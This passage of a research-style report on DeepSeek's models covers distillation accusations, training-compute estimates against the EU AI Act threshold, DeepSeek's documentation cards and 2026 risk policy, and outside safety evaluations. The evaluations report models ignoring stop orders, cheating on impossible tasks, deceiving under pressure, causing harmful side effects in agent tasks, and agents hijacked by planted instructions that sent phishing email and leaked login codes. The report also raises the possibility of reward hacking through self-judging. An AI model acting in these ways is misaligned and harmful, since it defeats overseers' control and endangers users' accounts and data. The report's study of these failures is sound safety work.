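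In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA also accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling this extraction "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The token count doesn't support that claim for pre-training, where DeepSeek alone used trillions of tokens, but the claim is more plausible for post-training.

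In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) report that China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. Chen and Li also complain that the advisory contained no evidence. In its answer, the ministry defended distillation in general but didn't address whether DeepSeek's staff used disguised accounts.

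Anthropic has since reported a much larger figure for DeepSeek, 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. The exchanges took place more than seven months after V3.2 came out, so they can't have contributed to it.

### Why the published documents can't settle the matter

DeepSeek's denials are narrower than the accusations. It told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, and it described the data for V3's base model. Its documents on V3.1 and V3.2 contain no similar statement about post-training. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on examples generated by its own specialist models, but the V3.2 report doesn't identify the judge model for general tasks or list the data used to train the specialists. Another company's output could have entered at either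 point.

The accusers' evidence suggests that people at DeepSeek collected outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but doesn't show what they did with them. They might have used the outputs to train V3.2, or for an experiment that DeepSeek never released. Some of the traffic could have been ordinary testing, since DeepSeek compared V3.2 with GPT-5 and Claude on many benchmarks, though testing wouldn't explain the requests to reconstruct reasoning. Anthropic gave no dates for the 150,000 exchanges it reported in February, so readers can't match them to a particular model.

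Neither company has published the underlying logs, and both compete with DeepSeek. Anthropic argues in the same post that its findings strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

The weights don't help much either in establishing whether DeepSeek trained on other companies' outputs deliberately. If V3.2 writes like ChatGPT, the cause could be deliberate distillation or the web pages full of OpenAI answers that DeepSeek acknowledged in V3's data. An independent reviewer could probably find out by looking for the same passages in the American companies' logs and in DeepSeek's training files, but all of these are private. Anthropic's account is detailed enough to make it likely that DeepSeek's staff collected some of Claude's output, but it is unknown whether any of it went into V3.1 or V3.2.

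OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that distilled models tend to lose the original model's safeguards. This is plausible, because a developer who wants another model's skill at mathematics and coding has little reason to collect its refusals. But a developer can add its own safety training afterwards, and DeepSeek has not disclosed how much V3.1 and V3.2 received.

### Estimating the compute

In the V3.2 report, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to "fewer total training FLOPs" than the leading closed models, but it gave no total for either side. Readers can estimate V3.2's total with a standard formula. If a model has $N$ active parameters and trains on $D$ tokens, the number of operations is roughly

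$$C \approx 6\,N\,D$$

For each token, the model does two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Only active parameters count, because the others aren't used for that token. Counting all 671 billion of V3's parameters would make the compute estimate 18 times too high.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives both inputs for V3's pre-training, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

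$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

The 2.664 million GPU-hours DeepSeek used for pre-training provide a check, since they imply that each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations per second. That is realistic because an H800 can do roughly 990 trillion per second with sixteen-bit numbers and twice that with eight-bit ones.

V3.1 also has 37 billion active parameters, and V3.2 adds only the small indexer, so the same multiplier works for their extra tokens. DeepSeek didn't disclose the number of post-training tokens, so the formula doesn't work for that stage. The V3.2 report puts post-training at more than 10% of pre-training cost, and the table assumes exactly 10%.

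| Stage | Tokens | FLOP, in units of $10^{24}$ |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 14.8 trillion | 3.29 |
| Extension for V3.1 | 839 billion | 0.19 |
| Continued training for V3.2 | 946 billion | 0.21 |
| V3.2 post-training, at 10% | Not disclosed | 0.33–0.37 |
| Total | | 4.0–4.1 |

The range for post-training depends on whether "pre-training" means V3's original run or all three of the stages above it. The total also assumes that V3.1-Terminus had no extra base training. If DeepSeek built V3.1 on the finished V3 base model rather than an earlier checkpoint, V3's original 126 billion tokens of extension training would add 0.03 to the total.

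A total of about $4 \times 10^{24}$ is probably too low, because the formula works badly for long texts. V3's own extension took 119,000 GPU-hours for 126 billion tokens, about five times as many hours per token as its pre-training. The main reason is that the formula counts the work done by parameters and ignores the comparisons that attention makes between tokens. For a text of $L$ tokens, V3's published dimensions imply that these comparisons add roughly

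$$3 \times 61 \times 128 \times 320 \times L \approx 7.5 \times 10^{6}\,L$$

operations per token. Here 61 is the number of layers, 128 is the number of attention heads (the parallel parts of each attention layer), and 320 is the combined length of the lists of numbers that each head uses for a comparison. The factor of 3 covers the adjustment step as well. At 4,000 tokens, the length V3 used in pre-training, the comparisons add about 14% to the formula's result. At 32,000 tokens they more than double it, and at 128,000 they make it more than five times as large.

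This correction raises the compute for V3's pre-training to about $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ and nearly triples the compute for the V3.1 extension, to about $0.55 \times 10^{24}$. The total is nearly $5 \times 10^{24}$, excluding the compute for attention in V3.2's continued training, which sparse attention greatly reduces but does not eliminate.

### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate covers only the training stages that led directly to V3.2. It leaves out the separate post-training of V3.1, V3.1-Terminus, V3.2-Exp and Speciale, as well as failed runs and experiments, which DeepSeek also excluded from its GPU-hour count for V3.

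It also isn't clear whether the 10% includes the specialist models' training. DeepSeek applied the percentage to the whole post-training budget in the report's introduction, but to reinforcement learning alone in the discussion of results.

Making synthetic data also takes computing, and much of the output is discarded. For V3.2's search tasks, one agent wrote questions, several others tried to answer them, and another checked all the answers several times. DeepSeek kept a question only if the reference answer was correct and every attempted answer was wrong. It also discarded the artificial tasks that V3.2 never solved. DeepSeek doesn't disclose how many candidates it discarded, so outsiders can't estimate how much computing this took.

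DeepSeek also didn't identify the hardware on which it trained V3.1 or V3.2. The V3.2 report mentions H800s only in a chart of the cost per token of running the finished model, and it gives no figure for energy. Readers can roughly estimate the energy used to train V3. An H800 draws up to 700 watts, so V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours come to about 2 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling and other equipment. Readers can't make the same estimate for V3.2, because neither the chips nor the hours are known.

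### A percentage instead of GPU-hours

The V3.2 report's "exceeding 10%" is a much weaker disclosure than V3's GPU-hours because readers have nothing to check it against. They could check V3's hours against the cluster size, run length and token count, and the figures agreed.

The percentage is also only a minimum. Ten per cent of V3's pre-training would be about 266,000 GPU-hours, or $533,000 at DeepSeek's usual rate of $2 per hour. That is more than fifty times the GPU-hours used for V3's post-training, and nearly twice the 147,000 used for R1 and R1-Zero together. But "exceeding 10%" could mean 40%, which would raise the simple estimate in the table from $4 \times 10^{24}$ to $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

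The percentage is also ambiguous because DeepSeek expressed it as a share of "cost", which could mean money, GPU time or FLOP. In pre-training, these are roughly proportional. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time generating long answers one token at a time, which leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Therefore, 10% of the GPU time could be far less than 10% of the FLOP.

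A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose V3.2's final round of reinforcement learning lasted 5,000 steps (DeepSeek wrote only "thousands"), used R1's batch size of 32 questions with 16 answers each, and produced answers averaging 20,000 tokens, a mid-range length for V3.2 on reasoning benchmarks. The model would have generated about 51 billion tokens. Generating each token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter, running it through the reference model takes two more, and training on it takes six. The round would need about $1.9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or 0.6% of V3's pre-training. Counting attention would raise this somewhat, but not close to 10%.

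DeepSeek must therefore have used much larger batches than for R1, spent most of the compute on the specialists, or measured the cost in GPU time. Any combination of these would fit the published percentage. Publishing GPU-hours for each stage, as DeepSeek had done for V3 and R1, would have narrowed the possibilities considerably.

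## DeepSeek's 2026 transparency page, the V4 report and European documentation rules

In April 2026, DeepSeek began listing a new kind of document on its website, a card of a few pages headed "Technical Documentation". These cards are separate from the model cards that come with the weights. On 27 April, DeepSeek's *Transparency* page listed them for V3.2 and for V4, which DeepSeek had released three days earlier. The page had no entries for V3, R1 or V3.1.

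### The two cards, field by field

The cards for V3.2 and V4 have the same layout, with four tables followed by a statement about data.

The first table lists the provider's name, the model's name, the release date and "model dependencies". DeepSeek entered "N/A" under dependencies on both cards. This is odd for V3.2, because DeepSeek wrote in the architecture field of the same card that it added sparse attention to V3.1-Terminus "through continued training".

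The second table covers architecture, the kinds of input and output (text only for both models), context length and size. The V4 entry is a fair summary of the design in about a hundred words. In the third table, DeepSeek says it distributes the models as downloadable weights, under the MIT licence, and through its paid service.

The fourth table is about use. People who pay for the hosted service have to follow DeepSeek's terms of service. For the weights, the "Acceptable Use Policy" field only refers to the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict use, so in effect there is no such policy. The intended use on both cards is "everyday use, such as question-answering scenarios and general agent tasks", and neither card lists unsuitable uses. For the hardware needed to run the weights, DeepSeek refers readers to the model card on Hugging Face, but the V4-Pro card there doesn't list any hardware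 and refers readers to a folder of code.

The data statement is identical on both cards and describes public and licensed data in general terms. V4 trained on more than twice as much text as V3, including some new kinds, so the shared statement isn't very informative about either model.

Neither card has a figure for compute or energy, a benchmark score, a safety test or a risk assessment.

The V3.2 and V4 cards also list update dates earlier than their publication dates. DeepSeek says it published the V3.2 card on 17 April 2026 and updated it on 6 January 2026. For V4, it gives 27 April as the publication date and 24 April as the update. DeepSeek may have swapped the two labels, in which case it published the V4 card on the day of the release and revised it three days later. Or "updated" may mean the last edit before publication, in which case the V3.2 card was ready in January and DeepSeek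 held it back for over three months.

### The resemblance to the European form

The cards closely resemble the Model Documentation Form in the transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code explains how developers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024.

DeepSeek's four tables have the same headings as the first four parts of the form, in the same order. Many of the fields match too, including unusual ones such as "Technical means for model integration". The V3.2 card also has the form's phrase "Legal name for the model provider", which DeepSeek shortened to "Model Provider" for V4. DeepSeek left out some of the form's fields, such as the date the model reached the EU market.

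The match is so close that DeepSeek almost certainly worked from the form. But it doesn't mention the EU on the transparency page or the cards, and gives no reason for publishing them. It also wasn't on the European Commission's first list of signatories to the code, in August 2025.

The form marks each item for one or more of three audiences: the EU's AI Office, national authorities, and "downstream" developers, who build products on the model. Downstream developers should get their items without asking, while the other two audiences have to request theirs.

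| Part of the form | Main audience | DeepSeek's cards |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Downstream developers and authorities | Mostly complete |
| Model properties | Downstream developers and authorities | Mostly complete |
| Distribution and licences | Downstream developers and authorities | Complete |
| Use | Downstream developers and authorities | Complete, but partly by reference to other documents |
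| Training process | Authorities only | Absent |
| Training data: type, origin and curation | Downstream developers and authorities | General statement |
| Training data: amounts and how the developer obtained it | Authorities only | Almost nothing |
| Compute and energy | Authorities only | Absent |

Omitting the compute and energy figures is therefore consistent with the form, since DeepSeek could have recorded them privately for the authorities. The data statement is harder to defend, because downstream developers are supposed to learn where the data came from and how DeepSeek curated it.

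The form has no fields for safety results, so completing all of it would not have disclosed any. Under the code, developers of the most capable models describe their safety tests in a separate report to the AI Office.

### The exemption for open models

The AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models four basic duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform downstream developers, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Under the Act as adopted, these duties applied to new models from August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them with fines from August 2026.

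An open model is exempt from the first two duties if it has a free and open-source licence and its developer publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which is one of the most permissive. The cards mostly cover architecture and use, so they are roughly what a company would publish to rely on the exemption. They would also be a reasonable start on meeting the two duties for a company that expected to lose the exemption.

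The exemption doesn't cover the public summary of training data. The Commission's template for that summary has fields for the names of web crawlers and of the websites that supplied the most text. DeepSeek's data statement gives neither, so it could not serve as the summary.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer then has to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with adversarial attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

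A compute threshold is easy to apply before anyone has tested a model, but it is a crude measure of danger, since a model just above it is no more dangerous than one just below. V3.2, at roughly $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, was well below the threshold, while V4-Pro is very close to it.

### What the V4 report discloses

DeepSeek released V4 as a preview on 24 April 2026, in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), runs to more than fifty pages and covers most subjects in much more detail than the V3.2 report.

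**Architecture.** DeepSeek designed V4's architecture mainly to handle inputs of a million tokens efficiently. The model alternates between two kinds of attention layer. The first merges the stored results for every four tokens into one entry and then, much as in V3.2, picks the most relevant entries. At a million tokens, V4-Pro uses 1,024 of the 250,000 entries in each of these layers. The second kind merges the results for every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all of the entries, about 7,800 at a million tokens. At that length, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory for stored results.

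DeepSeek also changed how signals pass between layers. In an ordinary network, each layer adds its output to a running signal. V4 has four parallel copies of this signal, and mixes them at each layer $l$:

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\,F_l(A_l X_l)$$

Here $X_l$ holds the four copies, $A_l$ combines them into one input for the layer $F_l$, $C_l$ spreads the layer's output over the copies, and $B_l$ mixes the copies with one another. Multiplying by a new $B_l$ at each of 61 layers could make the signal grow uncontrollably. DeepSeek prevents this by keeping every entry of $B_l$ non-negative and making each row and column sum to one. Neither such a matrix nor a product of many of them can enlarge the signal. The report includes the dimensions of both models, so another laboratory could build the same network.

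**Training data.** DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens and V4-Pro on 33 trillion. It describes the text only by category: mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and other material. It says it favoured scientific papers and technical reports among the long documents, which is more than it disclosed for V3.1 or V3.2. It also filtered out web pages that software had generated in bulk, because training on too much machine-written text can degrade a model. DeepSeek names no datasets, websites or licensors in the data section.

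**Compute.** The V4 report's chapters on pre-training and post-training give batch sizes, learning rates and the steps by which DeepSeek lengthened the training texts from 4,000 tokens to a million, but not GPU-hours, cost or the total number of operations. The V3.2 report gave a vague percentage for post-training compute, which DeepSeek did not repeat.

**Training method.** As with V3.2, DeepSeek first trained specialist models, this time more than ten. It then replaced V3.2's final round of mixed reinforcement learning with "on-policy distillation". The final model, or student, writes its own answers, and DeepSeek trains it to match the probabilities that the specialists would have given each token. The quantity it minimises is

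$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$, $w_i$ is that specialist's weight and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Because the student practises on its own answers, it learns to recover from its own mistakes, which it would not learn from copying finished answers. DeepSeek compares the probabilities for all of the roughly 129,000 tokens in the vocabulary, because the cheaper method of looking only at the chosen token made training unstable.

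For tasks that a program can't check, the model being trained also judges its own answers against written rubrics, and DeepSeek trains its judging at the same time. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores "highly robust" but gives no measurements to support this. This setup seems to invite reward hacking, since the model may have the same blind spots when judging as when writing. The report also omits the rubrics, the specialists' weights and the number of training examples. DeepSeek refers readers to its earlier papers for the reinforcement-learning settings, but the V3.2 report left out most of those settings.

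DeepSeek was more open about its difficulties in pre-training. The training runs had sudden jumps in error, which DeepSeek controlled by choosing each token's experts with a slightly older copy of the network and by capping extreme values. It admitted that it doesn't fully understand why either technique works.

**Capability tests.** The main table has 22 benchmarks and covers three closed models and two other Chinese ones. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. It also reported that Claude Opus 4.5 beat V4-Pro by 52.0% to 45.9% on the hardest Chinese writing prompts. In a survey of 85 DeepSeek developers and researchers, 52% gave a clear yes when asked whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model, and another 39% leaned toward yes.

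**Safety tests and risk assessment.** The report has no chapter on safety, and DeepSeek describes no tests for harmful output, jailbreaks or dangerous abilities in the chapters on training, evaluation and limitations. In those chapters, "risk" refers to the risk of degrading the model with machine-written text, the engineering risk of a bold new architecture, and "medium-risk decisions" that a user might ask the model about. DeepSeek reduced the engineering risk by keeping many components it had already tried. "Adversarial scenarios" appears in an instruction for the model to check its reasoning more thoroughly. The limitations DeepSeek lists are the architecture's complexity and poorly understood training problems.

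DeepSeek names mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following as examples of the specialists' subjects. The report doesn't mention a safety specialist, though there might have been one. The omission matters more for V4 than for earlier models because the student gets its final behaviour from the specialists. If none of them had learned to refuse dangerous requests, the student would have had little chance to learn this at that stage.

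DeepSeek also published the base models of V4-Pro and V4-Flash. These have had no post-training, so any refusals are a by-product of the text they were trained on.

### Is V4-Pro above the threshold?

The usual formula, six operations per active parameter per token, gives a total for V4-Pro's pre-training of

$$6 \times (4.9 \times 10^{10}) \times (3.3 \times 10^{13}) \approx 9.7 \times 10^{24}$$

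This is 97% of the EU threshold. The report's abstract gives "more than 32T" tokens for both models, but DeepSeek gives 33 trillion for V4-Pro twice in the body, including in the detailed training settings. V4-Flash, at about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$, is far below the threshold.

A gap of 3% is smaller than the formula's error, because the formula leaves out the comparisons that attention makes between tokens. In V4-Pro, every layer compares each token with the 128 tokens before it, in addition to the merged entries. Using the published dimensions (61 layers, 128 attention heads, and lists of 512 numbers for both the comparison and its result), this costs about

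$$6 \times 61 \times 128 \times 1024 \times 128 \approx 6.1 \times 10^{9}$$

operations per token, which brings the total to $9.9 \times 10^{24}$. The merged entries add more. If all the training texts were 4,000 tokens long, they would bring the total to about $10.3 \times 10^{24}$. Many texts are shorter, and DeepSeek blocked comparisons between separate texts in the same batch, which lowers the figure. The later stages used much longer texts, which raises it. Pre-training alone therefore took almost exactly $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the published figures aren't precise enough to show whether it went over.

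Post-training could have brought V4-Pro to the Act's threshold. Under the Act's preamble, all computation intended to improve a model before release counts, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. By the simple formula, V4-Pro needed only another $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to reach the threshold. Generating a token, having a specialist of the same size score it and training on it takes about ten operations per active parameter, so about 600 billion tokens would be enough. Divided among ten specialists and the final distillation, that is about 55 billion tokens each. One round of reinforcement learning with R1's batch size, 5,000 steps and 20,000-token answers would produce nearly that many.

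DeepSeek could have used less compute than this, particularly if V4-Pro shared smaller specialists with V4-Flash. But V3.2's post-training used more than 10% as much compute as pre-training, and there is no sign that DeepSeek cut back for V4. V4-Pro is probably slightly over the threshold.

If so, the exemption for open models doesn't apply to V4-Pro, and DeepSeek must give the EU authorities a risk assessment and the results of adversarial tests. It may have done so privately, since the Act doesn't require developers to publish these documents in full. The V4 card doesn't state the total compute or mention the threshold. DeepSeek would lose little by publishing the pre-training total, because anyone can already calculate it to within a few per cent, but the post-training figure would be new information.

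### The updates after April

DeepSeek has updated V4 several times since the preview. V4-Flash-0731, released at the end of July, appears in DeepSeek's change log but not in its list of news posts. V4-Pro-0813 followed two weeks later. On 12 August, Willison (2026) linked to another company's page in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* because he could find no obvious announcement from DeepSeek. DeepSeek's news list now includes a post dated 13 August, and the weights are public.

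In its model card for the August version, reproduced in *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* by the software company Unsloth, DeepSeek wrote that the model keeps the preview's structure and has "greatly enhanced agentic capabilities". DeepSeek also added a module that helps the model write answers faster. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) refers readers to the April report for the rest of the design. NVIDIA again lists the collection and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed", both there and in its *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026).

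On DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, V4-Pro's score rose from 12.8 to 62.7 and V4-Flash's from 7.3 to 54.4. The April report describes how DeepSeek trained the previews, so it doesn't explain these gains.

One of the benchmarks, CyberGym, bears directly on safety because it tests whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, a skill that helps both people who fix such flaws and people who exploit them. V4-Flash went from 38.7 to 76.7 and V4-Pro from 52.7 to 83.3, according to NVIDIA. In the same table, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 83.1, in a version that passed some requests to a weaker model. These scores are the closest to a dangerous-capability test among the published results for these updates, but they appear in a list of the model's strengths. NVIDIA's cards have no estimate of how much the weights would help an attacker and no refusal rate for requests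 to attack real systems. The comparison with other companies' models isn't entirely reliable, because Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.3 on CyberGym in the August table but 83.1 in NVIDIA's July table, the same score the August table lists for Fable 5.

DeepSeek's next releases differed more from the model described in the April documents. On 21 August, it released an experimental version of V4-Flash that handles more than text, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic’s Opus 4.8* (2026). The April model card for V4 lists text as the only format. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) reports that V4.1-Flash followed on 10 September, with 552 billion parameters, built-in image understanding and a new architecture. V4.1-Flash is nearly twice the size of V4-Flash, although its name suggests a small revision, and the V4 report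 can't serve as documentation for the new architecture.

DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash again on 17 October. In a series of posts on X, it promised better benchmark scores, faster work and shorter answers, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026). In November, it released a set of services for chatbot developers, and it lists "model safety" among them. If this is a filter like the one around its own chatbot, other companies can now buy the protection that DeepSeek advised them to build when it published R1's safety results.

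### The risk policy of December 2026

On 3 December, DeepSeek added a twelve-page document to its transparency pages. It summarises the company's policy for managing "systemic risk", a term the AI Act also uses. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. These closely match the four risks that the EU's code of practice singles out.

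According to 赵 (2026), in the Beijing News report *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, DeepSeek must establish three things in every area before each release: what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, it must repeat the tests without the filters of its hosted service. The R1 safety report had shown how much difference those filters make.

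The results place the model in one of three tiers, separately for each area. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes them as follows:

- L1: the model is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish the weights once the model passes the safety assessment.
- L2: the model equals or beats the strongest open-weight model but is below the frontier. DeepSeek must do further analysis, reduce the risks and obtain approval.
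- L3: the model has reached the frontier. DeepSeek can't publish the weights without documented evidence that the model is safely below the company's "red lines".

A new committee of at least seven people approves the release of weights at L2 and above. Its members come from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, in the business newspaper Yicai).

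The tiers are based on the sensible idea that a model adds little danger if people can already download a stronger one. But the bar for L1 rises whenever any company publishes a stronger model, even if it does so carelessly. If several developers each use the others' releases as a reference, they can all move towards dangerous capabilities, with each release adding only a little. The separate safety assessment is supposed to prevent this, but whether it does depends on where DeepSeek has drawn its red lines and how strictly it applies them.

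If DeepSeek had used CyberGym to set the tier for cyberattacks, V4-Pro-0813's score, level with Fable 5's, would have put it at or near L3. But one benchmark isn't enough to assess a whole risk area, and DeepSeek published the model's weights almost four months before the policy. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek later commissioned Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, to assess the model, and the assessment appeared on 25 November.

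According to 程, DeepSeek also promises in the policy to publish a model card with every general-purpose release and a technical report "where appropriate". The model card requirement would rule out a launch like that of V3-0324, which had an empty README, but DeepSeek could still skip the technical report, as it did for V3.1. At L3, DeepSeek must put the evidence of a safety margin in its internal records. The promise of a model card doesn't guarantee that the card will include safety results, and the V3.2 and V4 cards had none.

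## Safety tests of DeepSeek's models by outside bodies

Outsiders produced most of the public evidence on the safety of DeepSeek's models after R1. The main testers were a US government agency, two Chinese research institutes and the safety organisation FAR.AI. Their figures vary widely, partly because they attacked the models in different ways.

### The first tests, February to July 2025

Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts*, reported a test of the original R1 by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. All 50 prompts got harmful answers from R1, compared with 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek had published no safety results for R1 at that point, and it released its own figure under jailbreaks, 85.9%, seven months later.

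Shanghai AI Lab was the first to test DeepSeek's updated models for the most serious risks. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models, including V3-0324 and R1-0528, and seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between models. For most of these, the laboratory set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for intolerable danger. Under the framework, models below the yellow line are in the green zone and suit routine use, those between the lines need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and developers should suspend work on any that cross the red line.

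None of the 18 models crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or AI research, so both DeepSeek models were in the green zone for those two risks. Most of the models were in the yellow zone for manipulation, and the laboratory couldn't rule out that most belonged there for biological and chemical risks too. One of its biological tests checked whether a model can find mistakes in a laboratory procedure. DeepSeek's safety report on R1 has no test of this kind.

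These results are fairly reassuring about DeepSeek's models of early 2025. But models in the yellow zone require controlled deployment, and nobody can control the deployment of weights that are already public. The results also went out of date quickly. On GAIA, a test of agent work, Shanghai AI Lab measured 20.0 for V3-0324 and 50.3 for R1-0528, which DeepSeek released two months later.

### The US government's evaluation of R1, R1-0528 and V3.1

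The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 public and private benchmarks.

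TechRepublic reported that CAISI ran the models' weights locally rather than through the developers' services. This can be true only of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because the weights of the other three aren't public. The DeepSeek results therefore apply to the downloadable models, without the filter around DeepSeek's own chatbot.

One group of tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on US frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. DeepSeek's rates were also high in absolute terms, so the ratio isn't just a result of low US rates. TechRepublic reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor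 login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the US models.

V3.1, which DeepSeek had promoted mainly for its agent work, was therefore easier to hijack than R1-0528, the model it replaced.

CAISI also tested openly malicious requests. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the US reference models. TechRepublic gives ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the US models on requests such as phishing and malware. However, the DeepSeek models were less skilled at cyberattacks. V3.1 solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, compared with 74% for GPT-5.

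CAISI also measured how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. According to NIST, the DeepSeek models did so four times as often as the US models. The absolute rates for V3.1 were modest, at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2–3% for the US models. CAISI ran the weights itself, so this behaviour must come from the model's training and not from a filter on DeepSeek's servers. In a December evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested. CAISI had enlarged its question set by then, so the two evaluations' scores aren't comparable.

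### V3.2 and Speciale

The most informative study of V3.2 is *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. It tested 22 models, including V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale. The table gives percentages of unsafe results, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 for comparison.

| | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to plain requests | 0.33 | 11.67 | 0.00 |
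| Harmful answers under jailbreaks | 9.60 | 45.33 | 0.07 |
| Restricted scientific content under jailbreaks | 21.80 | 55.33 | 1.64 |
| Ignoring an order to stop | 33 | 100 | 5 |
| Harmful side effects in agent tasks | 20.0 | 30.0 | 4.1 |
| Cheating on impossible tasks | 0.65 | 1.94 | 0.32 |
| Carrying out unsafe robot instructions | 58.68 | 65.50 | 69.41 |

The percentages in the first two rows fit a set of 300 questions, each asked once plainly and once with each of five jailbreak methods. V3.2 gave a harmful answer to one plain question and Speciale to 35. Under jailbreaks, V3.2 failed about 144 times out of 1,500 and Speciale about 680. Speciale had the highest rate of any model in both rows and in the row for scientific content.

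Tong and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between capability and safety, in which better reasoning takes up space in the network that safe behaviour would need, but the data doesn't establish this. A simpler explanation, based on DeepSeek's report, is that V3.2's training included "human alignment" data and Speciale's reinforcement learning did not. Either way, DeepSeek published Speciale's weights without warning in its report that the model was much less safe than V3.2.

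The results were better for cheating, on which DeepSeek had published nothing. The benchmark gives a model tasks that it can pass only by exploiting a flaw in the test, and both DeepSeek models did so in under 2% of cases.

Some of the study's other scores are hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 100% for ignoring orders to stop, as Speciale did. On plain requests for scientific content, nearly every model, including Claude, scored between 23% and 30%, which suggests that the rate depended more on the questions or the judge model than on the models being tested. The study also reports scores of 49.1% for V3.2 and 0% for Speciale on a benchmark made of photographs, although both models accept only text.

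A separate set of tests covered social behaviour. V3.2 had a deception rate of 62.75%, the second highest of the 22 models. Part of that score comes from a benchmark that compares a model's statements with and without pressure. The psychological manipulation test distinguished less between models, since V3.2, Speciale and more than half of the others scored 100%.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a public competition in which people tried to hijack 13 models, one of them from DeepSeek. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants couldn't single out a developer they disliked. They also switched off reasoning for most of the models, including DeepSeek's, which may have changed how those models behaved. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts by over 400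 people, with at least one success against every model. DeepSeek's model therefore differed from the others only in how vulnerable it was, though the differences between models were large. Attacks that worked on the more secure models tended to work on the less secure ones, but not the reverse.

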